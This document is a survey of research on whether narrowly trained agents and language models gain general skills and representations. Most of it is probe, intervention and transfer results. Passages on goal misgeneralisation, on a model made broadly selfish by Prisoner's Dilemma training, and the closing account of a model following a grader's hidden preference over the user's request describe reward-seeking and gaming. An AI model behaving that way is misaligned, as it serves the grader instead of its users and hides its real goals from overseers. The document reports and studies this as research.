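DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) also varied the goal. It was the first paper to use XLand, the simulated world in which the company later trained the Adaptive Agent. A task in XLand combines a landscape, a game and up to two other players. The game gives each player a goal built from simple relations, such as being near a purple sphere, holding it, seeing an opponent or standing on an orange floor.

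A goal can offer several options, each with several conditions. Let $\phi_{ij}(s)$ be 1 if condition $j$ of option $i$ holds in state $s$, and 0 if it does not. The reward at each step is

$$r_g(s) = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}(s)$$

A goal has one or more options, each made up of conditions, and the agent earns 1 on every step when all the conditions of at least one option hold. For example, if the goal is to hold a purple sphere near a yellow pyramid or stand on the orange floor, it earns 1 whenever it does either. With about 200 relations and three options of three conditions each, there are more than $10^{37}$ different games for two players. A landscape of nine by nine tiles can take more than $10^{16}$ forms.

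The training program kept changing the mix of tasks in response to the agents' performance, because picking tasks evenly from this space did not work well. Each new generation of agents began by imitating the one before.

The final agent, which received a first-person view and its goal as inputs, had trained on 700,000 games. It scored at least some reward in every held-out task that people could solve. It had never trained on Capture the Flag, but it found the opponent's cube and carried it home. It also did well at hide-and-seek.

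The agent's first attempts at new tasks were far from the best possible, even when they scored some reward. Another 100 million steps of training, which took about half an hour, could improve its performance drastically. Agents starting from random parameters often failed completely with the same training. The advantage from earlier training was much larger here than for the hide-and-seek agents of Baker and colleagues in their transfer tests.

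Stooke and colleagues also describe behaviours that seemed generally useful rather than suited to one task. When the agent did not know how to reach its goal, it tried things until it recognised that it had succeeded, and then stopped, even though the reward was not among its inputs. It looked for other players to find out what they were doing, and it tagged players who held an object it needed, which removed them from the world for three seconds. It also used objects as simple tools.

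Of these behaviours, experimenting and tagging were not among the relations used to build the goals, so they were not rewarded directly. Looking for other players is a weaker example, because seeing an opponent was the goal in some XLand games. The agent may have carried over a habit that had once been rewarded directly.

The held-out games also reused familiar parts. Capture the Flag in XLand means getting cubes onto floors of the right colour, and the agent had plenty of practice with cubes, floors and rivals, though not in this combination. This is farther transfer than from one CoinRun level to another, but the controls, the physics and the terms used to define goals stayed the same.

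Pursuing one goal can also teach an agent about others. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, give the example of someone who passes the dentist on the way to the supermarket and later knows where to find the dentist. They used Craftax, a harder game related to Crafter, with 512 goals that ranged from standing next to a tree to crafting a diamond pickaxe. Their network estimated the value of every action for all the goals at once, so each step of experience trained all of them. If the agent achieved a difficult goal by accident while pursuing another, it could begin to achieve that goal on request.

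This method beat the standard one with 512 goals but not with 136, and it could do worse on easy goals. The researchers think a network preparing for every goal has less capacity for the one it is pursuing. Adding a second network that received the current goal from the start solved the problem. Since all 512 goals earned rewards in training, the experiment doesn't show a skill that was never rewarded. It does show that pursuing one goal can produce a lot of information about others, if the training uses it.

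### When the skill carries over and the goal does not

In every level of CoinRun, the coin is at the right end. An agent could learn to get the coin or simply to reach the end, and both would earn the same reward on millions of levels. If someone moved the coin to the middle, an agent that had learned to reach the end would still jump skilfully over every obstacle, but it would run past the coin. Generating more levels would not help, because only the coin's position separates the two goals, and that position never varies.

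This is an example of goal misgeneralisation. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) follow Langosco and colleagues in defining it as competently pursuing an unintended goal in situations outside training. It differs from the failures in Breakout and Go, where the skill itself broke down.

Brown and Young studied how an agent's training history affects the goal it ends up with. They trained agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes, then trained some of them on a second object. They placed the resulting 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. The 276 pairs of objects included some with a colour and shapes that no agent had trained on.

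Training did not determine what an agent should do with two unfamiliar objects, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, and if the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned to value the second goal's other feature much less.

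To explain this, Brown and Young propose that an agent values an object by summing the values of its features, and that training on a goal raises the values of the goal's features until their total reaches a fixed level. More noticeable features get a larger share of the increase. A simplified calculation with invented numbers reproduces the pattern. In it, the fixed level is 1, all values start at 0, and shape receives 80% of any increase and colour 20%.

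| Feature | After training on a red cross | After further training on a black cross | After training on a black cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Red | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

When the second stage begins, a black cross already has a value of 0.80, so only 0.20 remains to be learned, and black gets a fifth of that. Red keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. The agent now values a red cross at 1.16 and a black cross at 1.00, so it would tend to prefer its old goal to its new one.

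The full model has 57 adjustable numbers for all the agents together. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to matter less than the simplified calculation might suggest. Brown and Young used one type of network, one kind of maze and one run per training history. The greater weight of shape probably reflects the type of network.

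In the mazes, the agent's ability to find its way carried over to objects that had never earned a reward. Its goal also carried over, but in a form its designers had not chosen. A single score would have mixed these two results together.

### Whether an agent with many tasks is still narrow

CoinRun and XLand both rely on variety, but only CoinRun has a narrow objective. Its levels vary endlessly, but the agent is always rewarded for the same thing. The XLand agent earned rewards for hundreds of thousands of different goals. Each goal is narrow, but the training as a whole is not, so it is less surprising that such an agent picks up widely useful habits.

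The XLand goals are arguably all of one kind, since each is some arrangement of objects and players in space. On that description, the agent specializes in arranging things, and no amount of XLand training would teach it arithmetic. Calling a system narrow therefore tells readers little unless they also know which of its surroundings, opponents or goals varied in training.

The maze experiment by Cobbe and colleagues is better evidence than XLand that a narrow objective can produce a general skill, although the skill is more modest. Their agents were rewarded only for reaching a goal and learned to search mazes they had never seen. But the test mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes and were at most 25 squares wide. The experiment did not test whether the agents could search a larger maze, or a place with doors and stairs.

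## What researchers find inside narrowly trained networks

An agent that finds its way through unfamiliar mazes might remember a map or follow a simple rule, such as keeping a wall on its left. Both methods work in many mazes, so researchers cannot tell from the agent's behaviour which one it has learned. The difference matters because a map would help the agent reach other destinations, while the rule might not. Researchers therefore examine the network itself.

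### Probes and interventions

Each unit in a network responds to the current input with a number, its activation. A probe is a small model that learns to read some quantity, such as the agent's position, from a list of activations. The simplest probes are linear. For a list of activations $g$, a linear probe calculates a score for each possible answer $k$,

$$l_k = w_k^\top g$$

and picks the answer with the highest score. It learns the weights $w_k$ from examples for which the researchers know the right answer.

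A successful probe can be misleading in two ways. First, the probe may have computed the answer itself from information in the input. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw input or on the activations of an untrained network. Second, the network may contain the information only as a by-product of other computation, in which case removing it would not change what the network does.

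An intervention tests whether a network uses the information encoded in its activations. Researchers change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. If they edit the activations that encode an agent's position, and the agent then turns as though it stood somewhere else, those activations help to control its movements. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it shows causation rather than just correlation. The test still needs a control, usually a random change of similar size, because any large disturbance can alter behaviour.

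### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. An agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. It received the coordinates of the goal and sensed only its own movement, so it could detect a wall only when a step failed to carry it forward normally. Agents earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it. The reward had no term for mapping, and the network had no component designed for it.

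In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts. They scored 62.9% for efficiency, where 100% means always taking the shortest path. A wall-following algorithm scored 46%, even though it was given the better direction to turn at each wall. Without memory, the agents almost never succeeded, and their performance improved with longer memory, up to about a thousand steps.

After the first blind agent reached its goal, the researchers copied its memory into a second blind agent to find out what the memory contained. They trained the second agent to make the same journey from the same starting point, using the copied memory. In new houses, it scored 85.0% for efficiency. It left out the first agent's detours and took shortcuts through places the first agent had never visited. Agents trained to make the return journey did equally well, which would be surprising if the memory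 held only a list of turns.

The memory accounts for about 13 points of the rise from 62.9% to 85.0%, since second agents with an empty memory scored about that much lower than those with the real one. The other 9 points must have another source. When the researchers moved an untrained network along the same path, its memories were no better than empty ones, so training produced the ability to store useful information about a house.

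The transplant shows that the memory holds information another agent can learn to use, but it is weaker evidence of how the first agent used it. Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw floor plans from the memory. These plans overlapped with the true ones by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network. The maps were rough, but some correctly included walls the agent had never touched.

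Whether a map appears depends on the task. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest paths. It always succeeded in that house but never in a new one. The researchers also found no conclusive evidence of maps in the memories of agents with a depth camera. They suspect that sight allowed easier solutions, so the agents had less need for a map.

### Plans in an agent without a planner

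In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez et al., 2019) introduced a network for such problems. The network has no built-in planning procedure or separate model of the puzzle, but it repeats its internal computation several times before each move, which may help it plan. Guez and colleagues hoped this flexible design could learn planning procedures they had not specified.

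Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained one of these agents for 250 million steps and looked for plans inside it. For each square of the board, one linear probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square. Either probe could also predict "never". The probes predicted far better from the agent's activations than from the board alone.

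Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and some changed when the original route was blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predicted routes became more accurate.

To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

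| What the researchers redirected | Success with the probe's weights | Success with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Results with random weights varied widely from one set to the next, but the difference is large enough to show that the plans influence the agent's moves. The plans became readable at about the point in training when the agent began to benefit from waiting. In a replication, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), this benefit emerged within 70 million steps, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones.

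Planning is an instrumental skill here, because training rewarded the agent only for how it played. There is weaker evidence that the skill is general. Bush and colleagues give examples of the agent planning in levels with extra boxes or with walls that appear and disappear, but these levels are still Sokoban. They also found signs of planning in a similar agent trained on a version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

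### Look-ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network chooses a move in one pass from the current board, so any looking ahead has to happen inside it. The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not.

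Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for instance with one piece added. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the second run into the first. If the network then gave the correct move a much lower probability, the activations they had replaced held information it needed.

The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important to the network's choice of first move. Patching that square in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. A probe identified the second move's landing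 square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

These were hard puzzles that the network solved correctly, so the figures do not measure its ordinary play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence that the network considers several lines of play. How much it looked ahead depended heavily on the position.

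The chess network is a weaker example of an unrewarded skill than the Sokoban agent. Its developers trained it to match the results of searches guided by an earlier network. The training didn't specify how to look ahead, but the results it learned to match came from a program that looked ahead.

The same network sometimes finds the correct move but plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off its top-ranked move after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the later layers tended to favour safer moves.

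When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This supports their view that a learned preference for safety overrode the answer. However, on a general set of puzzles, the same edit also let the network solve about a third of those that no layer had solved, so it did more than recover answers the network had already found. The search used in training would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the training target did not cause the network's errors.

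### The board behind a list of moves

In Othello, players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves with legal ones, without ever showing it a board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), they reported that a non-linear probe could read the position of the discs from the model's activations, while linear probes did poorly. Editing the activations to represent a different board changed the moves the model predicted.

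*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the same pattern of activations means "black" on one turn and "white" on the next. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked well, and simple additions to the activations were enough to control the network's moves. A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers looked for the wrong quantity.

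*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticised the methods behind the earlier evidence, but its own tests on seven kinds of language model supported the same conclusion.

Legal play alone would have been poor evidence of an internal board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds up to 1,000. A program that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

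Researchers also compared an Othello network trained on championship games with one trained on synthetic games. Both did well on the usual tests. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, the network trained on synthetic games still played almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert games cover a narrower range of positions, which may be why the network trained on them learned less about the rules.

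### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in networks that predicted the next turn of a taxi ride from its start, destination and turns so far. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three nearly always predicted a legal turn. The network trained on true shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new start and destination pairs.

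The researchers then applied two stricter tests. The first uses the fact that two rides that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination also have the same legal continuations. The compression score measures how well a network follows this rule, with 1 as a perfect score. In the second, the detour test, they replaced some of the network's turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, and counted how many rides remained valid.

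| Training routes | Compression score | Valid rides with 10% detours | Intersections identified reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The last column gives the share of intersections that Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas could identify from the activations with at least 90% accuracy (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026).

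The network trained on shortest routes was excellent at its task but had a poor internal map of Manhattan. The network trained on random routes had by far the best map, but it still failed on about half of its rides when three quarters of its turns were detours. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map.

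Beckmann and colleagues disagree about this network. They edited its activations to encode the taxi at a different intersection, one move from the goal. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the turn that led to the goal from there. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections. So the network has an accurate map and uses it to choose turns.

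The network makes mistakes mainly when it loses track of where it is on the map. Rides in the test that produced the impossible streets typically began 32 moves from the goal, compared with 9 in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success in a severe detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, which still left many failures. Because the network can't use its good map reliably, its directions may be little more useful than those from a network with a bad map.

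### Orbits, grid cells and the choices of designers

The second study by Vafa's group, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a network could apply what it had learned to a new task. The researchers trained a network to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further, on a small number of examples, to predict the gravitational force on each planet.

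The force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula to fit the predictions for each of five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, none resembling Newton's law. A comparison model given the planets' true masses, relative positions and velocities led to the correct law every time. The network had learned to continue orbits without learning anything it could readily turn into a theory of gravity.

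In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the network's design, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins. Training had only partly taught the network which bins were next to each other. In a simplified version of the task, they used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. A network given 100 past positions then represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, much as Kepler described orbits, while one given only the latest two represented the force, as in Newton's account.

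The network with the longer context predicted more accurately, so training for prediction did not favor Newton's account, even though that account would be more useful for other problems in physics. These results come from linear probes without interventions, so they do not show that either network used the quantities it represented.

The designers' contribution is also disputed in research on grid cells, which are neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. Networks trained to keep track of their position sometimes develop units with a similar pattern. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer et al., 2022) argues that this pattern depends on particular choices by the designers and does not follow simply from training a network to navigate. If so, the pattern is weaker evidence than it appears that navigation naturally leads to a particular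 kind of map.

Other work lends this objection some support. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reports grid-like units in navigation networks with suitable training settings, but also grid-like behaviour in networks for tasks unrelated to space. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theory, notes that many different choices about architecture, training or regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting) may produce such a signal, and that researchers often struggle to test them all. Finding a familiar pattern in one network is therefore weak evidence that the task itself produced it.

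### From the trained task to other tasks

The Othello networks are the clearest example of a representation that is useful in one task and of little help in another. Vafa and colleagues assigned a random 0 or 1 to each board position and trained networks on a small number of examples. A network that bases new learning on the board should give the same answer for any two move sequences that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer with Othello training scored 0.703, and one without it scored 0.708. Othello training improved the other four kinds of network on this measure, but it made all five worse at giving different answers for different boards.

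When the researchers trained networks to draw the board, the drawings often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right legal moves. The original training does little to make a network distinguish two boards that allow the same moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network likewise represents intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways. This grouping helps in the trained task, because a network that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn. But in a new task, such as determining which player has more discs, it can hide the differences that matter.

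A network can therefore represent something without acting on it, as in the chess puzzles, or act on it in the trained task without being able to apply it elsewhere. The theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain world models does not rule out either possibility. Even the blind agents' maps were useful for the return journey only to second agents trained to make it.

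## Language models trained on one domain and tested on others

Training on Othello did not help a small transformer learn something new about the same boards. Language models are more likely to carry skills over, because they start with some knowledge of almost every subject and because a habit such as working through cases one by one can help with a contract as well as an equation. Rewarding a model only for solving mathematics problems might therefore also make it better at programming or legal work.

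Researchers can test whether training on one domain improves performance on others by using models that other people have released. They look up what each model was trained on and compare its scores with those of the model it was made from. This covers many models with little compute, but the models differ in size, data and training method, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Researchers can also train a model on a single domain themselves and test it on many. This isolates the effect of the training but takes more compute, so they usually do it with only one or two fairly small models.

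Two research groups used both designs and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics carry over well to other domains. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Breaking Barriers* that such gains carry over inconsistently and can vanish in domains that need a different kind of reasoning.

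### Mathematics by reward and by imitation

Huan and colleagues first tested more than 20 released models that did well at mathematics. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually improved in other areas too, while those trained by imitation often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a conversation.

They then trained copies of the base model Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy earned a reward for each correct final answer. Two others imitated correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One of these used solutions written with the larger model's "thinking" mode on, which produces long deliberations, and the other used solutions written with it off. The table shows the average percentage score on four tests of each kind.

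| Kind of test | Base model | Reward | Imitation, thinking on | Imitation, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.2 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 | 44.1 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |

(The paper prints an average of 60.0 for the rewarded copy on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

About two thirds of the rewarded copy's gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, where its score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The two imitating copies rose to 68.6% and 69.3% on it. All three probably improved this much because the base model often failed to give its answers in a form the test accepted, and each kind of training fixed this. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught all three copies that much about planning.

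On the other three tests in that group, the rewarded copy gained an average of 9.5 points, mostly in graduate-level science and programming. The imitating copies stayed within a point of the base model. This is better evidence that rewards for mathematics helped with other subjects and imitation did not.

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain in another group of tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

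$$\text{TI}_{\text{other}} = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}} \times 100$$

The index can be misleading. The copy that imitated solutions with thinking off scored 741.5, against 79.6 for the rewarded copy, because its gain in planning was divided by a very small gain in mathematics. Without the planning test, the rewarded copy's index would be about 15, and the imitating copy's would be negative.

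On tasks that need little reasoning, the rewarded copy did better partly because its training did less damage to existing skills. It followed instructions about as well as the base model (70.0% against 69.2%), while the imitating copies fell to about 42%. Huan and colleagues traced this to how much each kind of training changed the model's choice of words. When they asked for a resignation email, only 14 tokens in the rewarded copy's answer had a different rank in the base model's predictions, compared with 158 for an imitating copy. The imitating copy had learned to deliberate at length, even when writing an email, and its changed words included "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively".

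A likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives, while imitation pushes it towards another model's style. The experiment compares these two methods well, but it doesn't compare rewards for correct answers with random rewards, which have also improved some Qwen models at mathematics. It therefore can't show how much of the gain in science and programming depended on rewarding correct answers.

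### Training on mathematics, programming or knowledge

Hu and colleagues tested 18 released models on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. On average, the models scored 2.87 percentage points higher than their starting models in the domains they were trained on and 3.19 points lower in the other domains.

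The models behind these averages differed widely. Eight of the 18 got worse even in their own domains, so they had no gain to carry over. Another model gained 30.12 points in programming and lost 23.31 elsewhere. Its starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had solved only 0.5% of one set of simple programming problems, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved 67.3%. The larger model could probably solve many of them but did not answer in the expected form, so part of its later gain may have had little to do with programming skill.

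For the controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, each on 40,000 problems from one domain. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over the tests in each domain with every test counted equally.

| Training domain | Mathematics tests | Programming tests | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
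| Programming | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Knowledge | +1.7 | −0.8 | −2.8 |

Most of these changes are small, and the researchers ran most of the tests only once. By their scoring, which gave more weight to tests with more problems, training on programming clearly improved programming performance. But the score of the copy trained on programming rose from 11.2% to 25.3% on one programming benchmark and fell from 65.2% to 53.0% on another.

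The copy trained on knowledge questions got worse on the knowledge tests, even though its reward rose by 71% during training. Hu and colleagues point out that questions about medicine, law and finance share no method, so practice with some may not help with others. But much of the loss came from a single finance benchmark, on which all three copies got worse.

The researchers explain the overall pattern by how similar the reasoning is in each pair of domains. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work through 1,470 tasks, and another model labelled each step as planning, calculating, checking and so on. They then measured the divergence between the mixes of steps in each pair of domains, where zero means the mixes are identical. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 between programming and knowledge.

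This fits the finding that mathematics training helped with programming but not with knowledge. It cannot explain why knowledge training helped with mathematics, because the divergence between two domains is the same in both directions. Hu and colleagues suggest that the looser reasoning in knowledge questions includes the stricter kind. That explanation is possible but odd, because the model got worse at the knowledge questions themselves.

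Longer training made the model more specialised. After 100 steps of mathematics training, it had gained 1.74 points in mathematics and lost 0.31 elsewhere. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.72 and lost 1.47.

Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The gap between its gains inside and outside mathematics was about 5 points, similar to the first model's. The researchers took this as evidence that reinforcement learning itself limits transfer. But the Llama model gained 1.41 points outside mathematics, whereas the first model lost 1.81, so a similar gap can occur even when some improvement carries over.

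The Llama model's score on a medical exam rose from 20.1% to 53.5% after training on mathematics alone. Here too, the model may have learned to finish its answers properly rather than learned anything about medicine.

### How much the two groups disagree

The two groups used several of the same or similar tests, so their mathematics-trained models can be compared directly.

| Test | Huan and colleagues, 14 billion parameters | Hu and colleagues, 1.5 billion parameters |
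|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 27.9 → 31.9 |
| Other mathematics (MATH-500) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 84.2 → 87.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 17.5 → 20.3 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA or MedQA) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 26.1 → 23.3 |

Hu's model was about a ninth of the size of Huan's, yet it started 24 points higher on MATH-500. DeepSeek had already trained it to imitate the long solutions of DeepSeek-R1, so it had made most of the available progress before the experiment began. Huan and colleagues started with a model that had only learned to predict text. Hu and colleagues excluded such models because they wanted starting models that could follow basic instructions.

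Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of baseline. Huan's gains include whatever a base model learns when it first has to answer questions, while Hu's mostly do not. The results differ less than the conclusions, since mathematics training improved programming and made little difference to medical questions in both experiments. Settling the remaining disagreement would require giving the same training to a base model and a tuned version of it, then scoring both on the same tests.

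The baseline also matters for the transfer from games to mathematics in *SPIRAL*. Imitating expert games was enough to produce more than half of the base model's gain, so only the rest is good evidence that competition taught it something useful. The Llama model may have gained so little because it could already follow instructions.

### What the starting model must already be able to do

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, studied when this kind of training works at all. They used questions about cause and effect, which come in three types. Suppose a fall in air pressure moves the needle of a barometer and also brings on a storm:

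- An association question asks how likely a storm is, given that the needle has dropped.
- An intervention question asks how likely a storm is if someone pushes the needle down by hand.
- A counterfactual question asks whether a storm that did follow a drop in the needle would still have come if someone had held the needle up.

Each question in the experiment fully described ten yes-or-no variables and the probabilities linking them, so the model needed no outside knowledge. It had to choose the right calculation and carry it out. Most of the reward depended on whether the final probabilities were within 0.01 of the correct ones, and a smaller part depended on whether they were in the right format.

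Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters with rewards on one of three types of question, and tested them on all three. They trained other copies by imitation to state the answer without any working. On types of question they had not trained on, the two larger rewarded models did better than the imitation-trained ones, but the smallest did not.

Before training, the small model tried to calculate step by step but rarely succeeded. After training, it usually stated an answer without calculating. The covariance between a trait and success would predict this change, since training makes calculating rarer if it succeeds less often than guessing. A reward for correct answers can therefore remove a useful habit from a model that isn't yet good enough to benefit from it.

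The larger models learned to calculate better. A single sum over eight unknown yes-or-no variables has 256 terms, and a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong. Training shifted these models towards removing one or two variables at a time and reduced errors such as treating an intervention as an observation, although the reward had no term for either improvement.

Models of every size failed on counterfactual questions. The standard method is to build a second copy of the network of causes for the imagined world, but none of the written solutions the researchers examined attempted this, before or after training. Explaining the method in the instructions made little difference.

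The comparison with imitation is partly unfair, because the imitating models answered without writing out their reasoning. On association and intervention questions, a 32-billion-parameter model that wrote out its reasoning, with no further training, beat the same model after training to answer directly. Some of the rewarded models' advantage therefore came from an ability they already had. The transfer was also near, since the questions were about the same kind of network.

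### Changes in disposition

Training can also change a model's tendencies rather than its abilities. A model that becomes more selfish or more honest has not necessarily gained a skill, since it may already have been able to behave either way. This section includes such changes because they can also spread well beyond the training task.

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its own payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Defecting always earns more points against a cooperative opponent that does not retaliate, and the model learned to defect.

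The researchers then gave the model other tests, including the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has no say. The model behaved more selfishly than before the training and gave more self-centred answers to a questionnaire on narcissism.

Training rewarded selfish play in one game and nowhere else. The only comparison is with the model before training. A useful control would be a copy trained against an opponent that punished defection, so that cooperating earned more reward. If that copy also became more selfish, the cause would be training on payoffs in general rather than practice at defecting. The model may also have learned to treat any situation with payoffs as a game to win, which is a narrower change than becoming selfish.

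Desirable dispositions can spread in a similar way. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a small part of a model's training rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The rest was ordinary training on a broad range of tasks. The comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but had no training on these traits.

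The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, which measured deception, harmful advice and attempts to cheat the grading, among other things. When the researchers rewarded the traits only in conversations about health, the model still improved on tests of honesty and cheating outside health. When they left out health and science conversations, it still gave better answers about health.

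Training rewarded these traits directly, so they don't count as unrewarded skills. They did, however, spread to subjects and tests that the training did not include, and the comparison with a matched model makes this transfer fairly convincing. The model was not narrowly trained, though, since even in the health-only version, only the trait examples were limited to health.

The model was also harder to push into harmful behaviour, both with hostile instructions and with further training on bad medical advice. In the further-training test, however, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might account for some of the difference.

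### Learning to follow the grader

A disposition to seek reward could affect a model's behaviour on almost any task. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves differently from one that pursues the intended goal only when the grader rewards something other than the intended behaviour. In one test, researchers asked a partly trained model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the request indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

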